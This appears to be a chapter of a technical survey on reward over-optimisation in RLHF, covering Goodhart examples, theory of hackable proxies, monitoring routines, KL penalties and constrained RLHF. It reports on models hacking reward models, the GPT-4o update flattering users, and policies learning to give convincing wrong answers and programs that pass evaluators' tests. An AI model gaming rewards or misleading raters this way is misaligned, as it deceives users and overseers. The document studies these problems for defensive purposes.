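A policy can also get worse without producing any new responses. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible responses. The reward model assigns a weight of 0.6 to true quality, defined as the probability that a response is acceptable, and 0.4 to a spurious feature.

| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
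|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy's correlation with true quality under the reference policy is 0.88, because good and fair responses make up 98% of the total and the proxy ranks them correctly. But it gives the hack the highest reward of the three.

Gans calculates the limit of very strong optimisation, where the policy always gives the hack and true quality drops from 0.743 to 0.4. The same formula also gives the policy's probabilities at intermediate strengths. At the weak setting β = 0.1, it multiplies the three reference probabilities by exp(6.2), exp(4.8) and exp(6.4). The products are about 241.4, 59.5 and 12.0, and dividing each by their sum, 313.0, gives the probabilities in the second row below.

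| KL coefficient β | Good | Fair | Hack | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | under 0.1% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first the policy mostly replaces the fair response with the good one, and true quality rises. Once the fair response is nearly gone, the policy can raise the proxy further only by replacing the good response with the hack. True quality peaks near β = 0.035 and falls below its starting value at about β = 0.008.

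In general, as 1/β increases, the optimal policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across that policy's responses. A high correlation under the reference policy therefore guarantees only that the first small step of optimisation raises true reward. By the time true reward peaks, the two rewards are no longer correlated across the policy's own responses.

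The hack becomes more likely than the good response when β falls below about 0.006. This threshold is the hack's lead in proxy reward divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the good response's reference probability to the hack's, or 0.02/ln(0.49/0.02). If the hack's reference probability were lower, it would need a larger lead, but this would grow only slowly, as with the gibberish response in the earlier example.

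A hack that scores only slightly higher on the proxy does more damage under best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the ranking and picks the hack whenever it appears among the n samples. Average true quality falls from 0.84 for the best of 4 to 0.65 for the best of 35 and 0.47 for the best of 100.

The flaw in this example is easier for an optimiser to exploit than most real flaws. A response that appears once in 50 samples would appear thousands of times in a dataset of 90,000 comparisons, and labellers would mark it down. A flaw that remains after labelling is more likely to involve text too rare for the labellers to have seen, so the reward model's error on that text must be larger to matter.

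### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can keep a policy safe from a faulty reward depends on the tail of the error's distribution, that is, on how large the rare errors can be. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. In such a distribution, as with personal wealth, a single extreme case can dominate the average.

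Their main theorem concerns a proxy reward that is heavy-tailed, with a finite average, under the reference policy. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The construction takes three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t and find the responses whose reward exceeds it.
2. Raise their total probability to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down all the others slightly.
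3. Let t grow. The boosted responses add at least about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is their original probability.

With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. Suppose the original probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10. For t = 1,000, the optimised policy gives responses with rewards above this threshold 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. Its average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the reward gain is the same, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the original probability were exp(−t), the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

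Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so if true quality has a light tail, its average stays close to the reference policy's, even though the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Increasing β does not remove these policies, because their penalty is already close to zero.

Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one family of those that score highly. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true quality might still improve. Bounding the reward rules out the problem but can distort the goal. For example, if a trading program were rewarded for its profits and that reward were clipped, losses beyond the lower limit would not reduce the reward any further, however large they were.

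El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. If the error is heavy-tailed but independent of quality, selecting by proxy score can undo earlier gains but cannot push average quality below its starting level. A better response needs less error in its favour to pass any given threshold, so the responses that pass are never worse on average than the rest. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, the average quality of responses above the threshold falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises.

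They then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were close to normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also close to normally distributed, but the results for Starling were ambiguous.

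Samples of this size are too small to detect events that occur once in a million responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to break language models' safeguards. The best sequence scored only about 2 points above the average, and its log-probability under the chat model was around −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. Best-of-n could reach the same divergence by choosing from about 1.7 million samples.

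This is fair evidence that heavy tails do not explain over-optimisation in those two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search found sequences that the policy would essentially never produce, while the dangerous errors are on text within its reach. A reward model with a limited context length also has a finite number of inputs, so its scores are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They could still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice.

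### Errors that depend on quality

In theory, optimisation should keep helping if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues saw a decline. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that error and quality are dependent, because the features that earn a response an undeserved high score also tend to make it worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

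The dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses whose quality is above 1 or below −1, and for the middling responses in between it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses with a proxy score of 2 then have an average true quality of 0.87. At a score of 3 the average is 0.45, and at 4 it is 0.29, because nearly every response with such a score is a middling one with a lucky error. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for extreme scores. By direct calculation the average eventually creeps up towards 1, the top of the middling band, but the initial fall is real.)

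Selecting for high scores therefore favours the responses whose proxy scores are most uncertain. In the example, this happens without heavy tails or any bias at a given level of quality. Reward models very probably have a similar unevenness, with larger errors on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. Kwa and colleagues did not measure how error and quality vary together, so dependence between the two remains their best explanation of the fall but has not been demonstrated.

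### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Almost no proxy is unhackable when the policy may be any probability distribution over responses, because the two rewards must then rank all policies identically, except in trivial cases where one of them is constant.

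Expected reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, so for a single prompt, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically only if the proxy equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A proxy that ranks the responses correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. For example, three responses might have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the worst response 70% of the time and the best 30% of the time earns a proxy reward of 3 but a true reward of 0.6.

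No learned reward model meets this standard, since its scores would need exactly the right spacing for every possible response. But the theorem shows only that a harmful switch exists, and training may never make that switch. In the example with the correct ranking, neither best-of-n nor the optimal policy under a KL penalty can lower true reward, because the covariance between the two rewards is never negative. The result also depends on allowing every mixture of responses, and Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist when the policy must come from a finite set.

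A real policy falls somewhere between the two. Its parameters are shared across prompts, so improving its responses to one prompt can worsen its responses to another. If a reward model overestimates the gain on some prompts, optimising against it could lower true quality overall, even if it ranks the responses to each prompt correctly.

### A geometric account of the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains when training on a proxy would follow a path that lowers the true reward. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which expected reward increases fastest. If the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart, a step straight along the proxy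 direction increases both rewards.

When training reaches the edge of the region, it cannot continue straight on, so it follows the edge in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward begins to fall.

An invented example with three responses to one prompt shows this effect. Initially, the policy gives a good answer 45% of the time (true reward 1, proxy reward 2), a poor answer 45% of the time (true reward 0, proxy reward 0) and a hack 10% of the time (true reward 0.2, proxy reward 3).

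| Stage | Good | Poor | Hack | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| At the edge | 54% | 0% | 46% | 2.46 | 0.63 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0.20 |

In the first stage, for every five points of probability that the poor answer loses, the good answer gains one and the hack gains four. Both are better than the poor answer, the hack only slightly, so true reward rises. Once the poor answer has no probability left, the hack can gain only what the good answer loses, so any further gain lowers true reward. The proxy and its errors are the same in both stages.

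A language model gives every token some probability, so its policy never quite reaches an edge. The corner becomes a smooth curve, as in Gans's example, where the probability of the fair response shrank before the hack became dominant. The account therefore also explains over-optimisation in language models, without assuming noise or unfamiliar text. It is much less useful for prediction, because the angle depends on the true reward, which nobody knows, and the number of possible responses is enormous.

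### From lower quality to catastrophe

In most of these accounts, the worst result is a useless or annoying response. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a far more capable optimiser that acts in the world. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, unlike objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating a person.

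Marklund and colleagues argue that a policy chosen without any information about the designer's wishes or the environment is usually harmless. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. But a highly capable robot that understood its environment perfectly and maximised an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy the contemporary value, and that of maximising the best uninformed reward function the primordial value. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the two.

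A real proxy contains some information, measurable in bits, about what the designer wants. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises almost any fixed consequentialist objective provably brings about catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of this information. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount provably avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. True quality therefore rises and then falls as capability increases, as it does with KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' curves, but the fall is much deeper.

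Marklund and colleagues say that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, such as a reward model trained on human choices. InstructGPT's labels contain very little information for a description of human preferences. A ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits, so rankings for 33,000 prompts carry at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. However, the reward model started from a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing, which also carries information about what people value. How much of that information ends up in the score is unknown, so the label count alone is not enough to establish that the condition for catastrophe holds.

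The assumption that the agent knows its environment and chooses the best possible policy for the proxy is further from current practice. Ordinary RLHF runs for a limited time and usually penalises moving away from the reference policy. An RLHF reward model for a chatbot also scores only text, with no access to what happens after the user reads it. The argument applies more directly to agents rewarded for results. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. If that agent does nothing, the grid runs as before. Even random actions would probably do little damage, since the agent needs considerable skill just to get a code change accepted.

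## Recognising over-optimisation during a training run

None of these explanations lets developers predict when true performance will peak in a particular run. Developers also can't detect the peak from the proxy reward, because it rises both before and after. They therefore need to take other measurements that the training does not optimise, often enough to see when these diverge from the proxy reward.

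### A monitoring routine

1. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy) at regular intervals, and have every checkpoint answer the same few hundred prompts, none of them from the training set.
2. Plot the average proxy reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy and against response length. Record how many responses run into the length limit.
3. Score the same responses with a second reward model that plays no part in training.
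4. Test each checkpoint on tasks that the reward does not measure, preferably ones with checkable answers.
5. Where the proxy reward keeps rising but another curve flattens or falls, ask people to compare responses from before and after that point, without telling them which are which.

Human comparisons come last because they are expensive. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points takes about 400 comparisons, and neighbouring checkpoints may differ by less than five points. The other checks need only computing time, and their results can be used to choose which checkpoints the raters compare.

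The plot should show the KL divergence from the original reference policy, which may differ from the KL divergence used in the training penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes runs that replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the penalty's KL divergence to zero, however far the policy has moved from the original.

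Even the right KL divergence is a crude measure of over-optimisation. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that it combines all changes to the policy, whatever their direction, so an exploit that needs only a small change barely raises it. Suppose the reference policy opens 5% of its responses with praise for the user, and training raises this to 95% while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is then 2.65 nats, far less than the 14 and 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' main summarisation policies. A sudden spike in the plot is a good reason to stop and read some responses, but a smooth curve is very weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model.

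### How much of the gain is length

Response length is easier to interpret. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of the increase in reward comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (assistant dialogues, with machine-made labels).

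They sorted the responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. Suppose that the average reward for short answers rises from 0 to 0.1 during training, and the average for long answers rises from 1 to 1.1. If the share of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The gain within each band is 0.1, so the shift towards long answers accounts for the other 0.6 of the overall 0.7 rise, or 86%.

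| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate after PPO | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT and Stack, response lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so few length bands had enough responses from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with triple the KL coefficient, which kept the lengths closer together. Length then accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD. Stack's share is probably the lowest because its responses were close to the length limit from the start.

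The last column of the table shows results with the reward model replaced by a formula that ignores what a response says and gives the highest reward to responses of a set length. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting responses with the original model's. The formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets.

The simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rate. Picking the longest of eight ordinary responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those responses averaged 141 tokens and the length-only policy's averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from padding and towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the policy's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%. A policy can gain a respectable win rate from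 a reward that contains no information about quality, so a good win rate during a run isn't enough on its own to show that the reward model is reliable.

The band comparison takes very little work to repeat at every checkpoint. If reward rises overall but not within the bands, the policy is mostly learning to write more. The comparison doesn't show whether this needs a remedy, because longer answers are sometimes better for containing more. Many of the available remedies change how the reward model is trained. Over-optimisation can also occur while length stays flat, since an answer can become more flattering or more confidently wrong without getting longer.

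### A second reward model and tasks outside the reward

A second reward model can take the place of the gold reward used in experiments. It should be trained from a different base model and on different comparisons, because otherwise it is likely to share the proxy's errors. It also has to stay out of the training objective, because adding its score to the reward would put it under as much optimisation pressure as the proxy. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that any detector used as a stopping signal or a penalty comes under optimisation pressure, but using the second model to choose among 20 checkpoints applies very little, no more than best-of-20.

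It is hard to find a second reward model that is independent of the proxy, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They removed formatting from 18,537 responses by trained policies, kept the words, and scored the results with the proxy and two stronger reward models, whose average served as the gold reward. Removing headers, bold type and list markers together lowered the proxy reward by 0.485 standard deviations and the gold reward by only 0.216, which exposed the proxy's excessive reward for formatting. But removing only headers and bold type lowered the gold reward by 0.313 and the proxy reward by 0.174. The scores can't show whether this formatting really helps readers or the stronger models share a bias towards it.

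Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in its appendix from training with a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek had built that model with some care. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, and applied the reward only to the final summary that a user reads, not to the reasoning before it.

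Even so, a chart in the appendix shows the helpfulness reward rising while the policy's performance falls on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. DeepSeek warns that training for more steps with such a reward may lead to reward hacking. In the second reinforcement learning stage of the final model, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The appendix includes no sample responses, so it is unclear what, if anything, the policy exploited. Training on everyday questions can also damage coding ability without any flaw in the helpfulness score, because the same parameters serve both. Either way, the reward curve would have looked like progress, while the coding test showed the loss of coding ability. Such tests can't measure qualities that have no answer key, including tone, tact and honesty about uncertainty.

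### The checks that passed a flattering model

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of this gap. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' clicks, made better use of the memory feature and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

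OpenAI's review had most of the parts of a sound monitoring routine, and the update passed both the offline evaluations and the user trials. But such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that had just gone into the reward, so a policy trained on that signal will naturally do well on that measure. The trials also measure side-by-side preferences and usage, which may likewise favour an agreeable model.

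Even the expert testers who had doubts worried more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for flattery before release, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI published no reward curves, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy improved before it got worse or the mix of rewards was wrong from the first step. Stopping earlier helps in the first case, but in the second there may be no good checkpoint to go back to.

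### When the raters are misled too

The GPT-4o testers at least sensed that something was wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people became worse at spotting errors as training went on.

In the reading comprehension task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens and a question about it, then chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. In the other task, it wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so Wen and colleagues could measure approval and correctness separately.

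They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used either a task-specific reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

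The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had the story in front of them and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
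| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. They had not become careless. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

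Training changed the model's wrong answers. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and they could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, although its wrong programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

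Human comparison can't serve as the final test, because a reward model learns from human judgements, including the mistakes people make when a wrong answer sounds right. A policy that produces more such answers raises both the proxy reward and human approval, and probably also the score from a second reward model trained on human preferences. These measures don't diverge, so nothing in the routine prompts a closer look. People who check anyway are likely to make the same mistakes if they have similar skills and time. Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check a few answers can make them too.

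The errors show up only when the model's outputs are compared with answers established in some other way, such as by a full test suite or, for the stories, by the combined judgement of several readers with no time limit. A sensible precaution is to slip questions with known answers into every batch the raters see and plot the share of wrong answers they accept. If this share rises from one checkpoint to the next, higher approval is weak evidence that the model is improving. Examining the model's internal activations was no substitute for these checks in these experiments. A similar method had detected bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

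Researchers disagree about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults found by reviewing the original study's code. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the story, and the policy saw only its beginning. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could improve its reward only by making its answers sound correct. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem statements.

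Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task using the general reward model, with the full story, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they shortened the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen explained to them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

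The reading percentages therefore probably overstate what a well-built pipeline would produce. The human measurements are still good evidence of what can happen when a reward is higher for convincing answers but can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A developer can fix that for a story by supplying the missing text, but that fix isn't available for a question that no rater can check.

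### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Once monitoring has exposed a flaw, the usual response is to edit the reward model by adding a penalty, retraining it or replacing it. Whether the edit helps normally becomes clear only after another run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* describes a way to estimate the effect beforehand:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of many prompts from the current policy.
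2. Score every response with the old and the new reward model, and take the difference.
3. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between this difference and a feature of interest, such as length or the number of headers.
4. Average over the prompts. A positive result predicts more of the feature, a negative one less.

Training favours the responses whose scores the edit raised most relative to other responses to the same prompt, so whatever they have in common becomes more frequent. Suppose the edit raises the scores of four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens by 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The covariance between length and score increase is +17.5, which predicts longer responses under the new reward model than under the old one.

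To test this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built eight versions of a reward model that gave more or less reward for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources. A ninth version was a placebo, retrained to keep its scores unchanged. They continued training six 1.7-billion-parameter policies against each of the nine, 54 runs in all, and fixed every forecast in advance.

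In two of the eight versions, responses grew until many hit the length limit, 48% in one version and 30% in the other. The main analysis excluded both versions under a rule set beforehand, which left 24 changes to predict (four features under each of six reward models). For 20 of these changes, the forecast direction was the same for all six policies, and all 20 forecasts had the correct direction after 200 steps. Together, the forecasts explained 82% of the change in headers and bold type, list markers, and length relative to the placebo.

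A more obvious method, which deletes a feature from responses and predicts from the difference in how much the score drops under each reward model, did worse. It explained 50% of the change overall. For length, it explained only 7% of the change, compared with 84% for the covariance. The deletion test doesn't account for the fact that an edit meant to reward headers can also reward the longer responses that tend to contain them.

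The covariance forecast also worked, without refitting, for three realistic replacements of the reward model. It predicted all seven consistent directions correctly and explained 66% of the change. In all three cases formatting and length increased, but the gold reward was higher early in training than it would have been under the old proxy. An increase in length alone therefore does not prove that a new reward model has made things worse.

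Quality was harder to predict. The same calculation, applied to the gap between proxy and gold reward, ranked the six edits almost correctly over steps 20–30, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160–200 the correlation was −0.77, and the edits that had looked best were mostly among the worst. The observed ranking also reversed, so a short pilot run would have misled a developer in the same way. The original proxy's average score moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations under any edit, and nearly all the late change was in the gold reward. The three realistic replacements kept their order throughout.

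The reversal seemed to be related to how far the policy had moved, particularly after edits that cut the reward for headers. In a follow-up experiment with cuts and increases of equal size, the policy moved further after the cuts, but the gold reward did not fall as the distance grew, so the cause remains uncertain. All the evidence comes from one small policy, mostly one training algorithm, and features that simple rules can count, and reward models replaced human judges. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking KL divergence from the starting policy and recalculating the covariance at later checkpoints. They can measure how the incentive has changed by then, but cannot yet predict the change before training starts.

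## Limiting how far the policy moves

When monitoring shows true quality falling behind the proxy reward, a developer can either improve the reward model or limit how strongly training optimises against it. Limiting optimisation usually takes less work because the reward model doesn't have to change. The most common limit is the KL penalty.

### How the penalty reaches each token

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write the reward for each token as

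reward for the token = r − β · [ln π(token | text so far) − ln π₀(token | text so far)]

In ordinary RLHF, r is zero until the last token, when the reward model scores the whole response. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response, so on average the policy pays β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Here is an invented three-token response with a final score of 2 and β = 0.1:

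| Token | Policy's probability | Reference probability | Log-ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The response's reward after the penalty is 2 − 0.132 = 1.868. Most of the penalty comes from the second token, whose probability tripled during training. A token that has become less likely than it was under the reference policy slightly increases the reward.

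The KL divergence can vary even when β is fixed, because it also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore use an adaptive coefficient, which rises when the KL divergence exceeds a chosen threshold and falls when it doesn't. The developer then sets that threshold, a budget in nats, instead of β. The logarithmic law of Aouad and his co-authors suggests how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons, but not what its initial value should be, so the developer still has to try several values and check the results.

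### A penalty or an earlier stop

Gao and colleagues tested penalties of several strengths on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, with a reward model of the same size. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A penalised run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence as an unpenalised run but settled at an earlier point, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

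Among all policies at a given KL divergence, the exact solution of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward. A penalty therefore helps training get more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence, but nothing in the formula makes the extra proxy reward correspond to better answers, so the wider gap is less surprising than it sounds.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on each update slowed the policy's drift from the original. This indirect effect seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

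Later results show that a penalty can prevent a collapse. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies against a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. The median score of five trained policies was 9.16 without a penalty and 16.81 with the best KL coefficient, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the unpenalised runs had continued well past their peak, and stopping them earlier might have worked as well as the penalty.

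By contrast, Singhal and colleagues' length-only policy did better on WebGPT with a KL penalty than without one, but the difference was only three points, and the raters were simulated.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) provides the best evidence for simply stopping training in time. It compares nine training methods by the highest gold reward each one reached, which is equivalent to stopping each at its best point. Plain GRPO, with no KL penalty, gained 1.27 over the initial policy. Only one of the seven methods designed to resist over-optimisation, two of which used ensembles of reward models, did better.

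A KL penalty therefore seems most useful as a form of early stopping. It makes a run settle near a chosen distance from the reference policy instead of moving past it, which helps when nobody knows exactly where answer quality peaks. There is little reason to expect it to produce better answers than a well-timed stop would. The penalty also prevents some real improvements, because it penalises a good answer that the reference policy rarely gives as heavily as an equally rare bad one.

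### Stopping each reward at its own threshold

Choosing when to stop training is harder when the reward combines several scores, because each score may cease to track true performance at a different point. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the value of a proxy reward beyond which further increases lower true performance. Their method, constrained RLHF, is designed to bring each reward to its proxy point and hold it there.

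They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the real reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for true performance, they averaged other automatic measures of wording and diversity. When they optimised either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

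The proxy points also depended on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the results of several runs, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the two they had found separately. The joint values worked better as thresholds than the separate ones.

Their most successful version solves

minimise KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to: average of each reward = its threshold

Training gives each reward a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and keeps adjusting it. The weight rises while the reward is below its threshold and falls while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. The KL term keeps the policy as close to the reference policy as the thresholds allow.

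This version did better than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. A version that maximised the rewards up to a ceiling did worse, probably because its training was unstable.

The thresholds need to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, performance rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Setting them 10% too high brought back over-optimisation. They also searched for the thresholds during a single run, checking true performance at intervals and moving the thresholds towards better results. This saved a lot of computation, though they caution that the range of sensible thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

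With only one reward, the constraint adds little because choosing its threshold is another way of choosing β. The policy that reaches a given average proxy reward with the least KL divergence has the same exponential form as the optimum under a KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the one-reward constraint as a baseline and finds the threshold by plotting runs against a gold model.

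Constrained RLHF gives up any improvement beyond the thresholds, including improvement that a different training path might have reached safely. It mainly requires some way to measure true quality, which for a real assistant would mean pausing to ask human raters. The experiment used no human raters, and its two automatic scores on a small model are very different from a modern reward model. The theory also guarantees only that the policy and weights converge on average, not that the final policy is a good one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses convergence of the final policy, but for constraints that set minimum levels for secondary goals rather than upper limits on a reward.

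### Charging more for rare responses

Another remedy is to change how the penalty measures distance. The chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm in the KL divergence with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over y drawn from π, of [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1]

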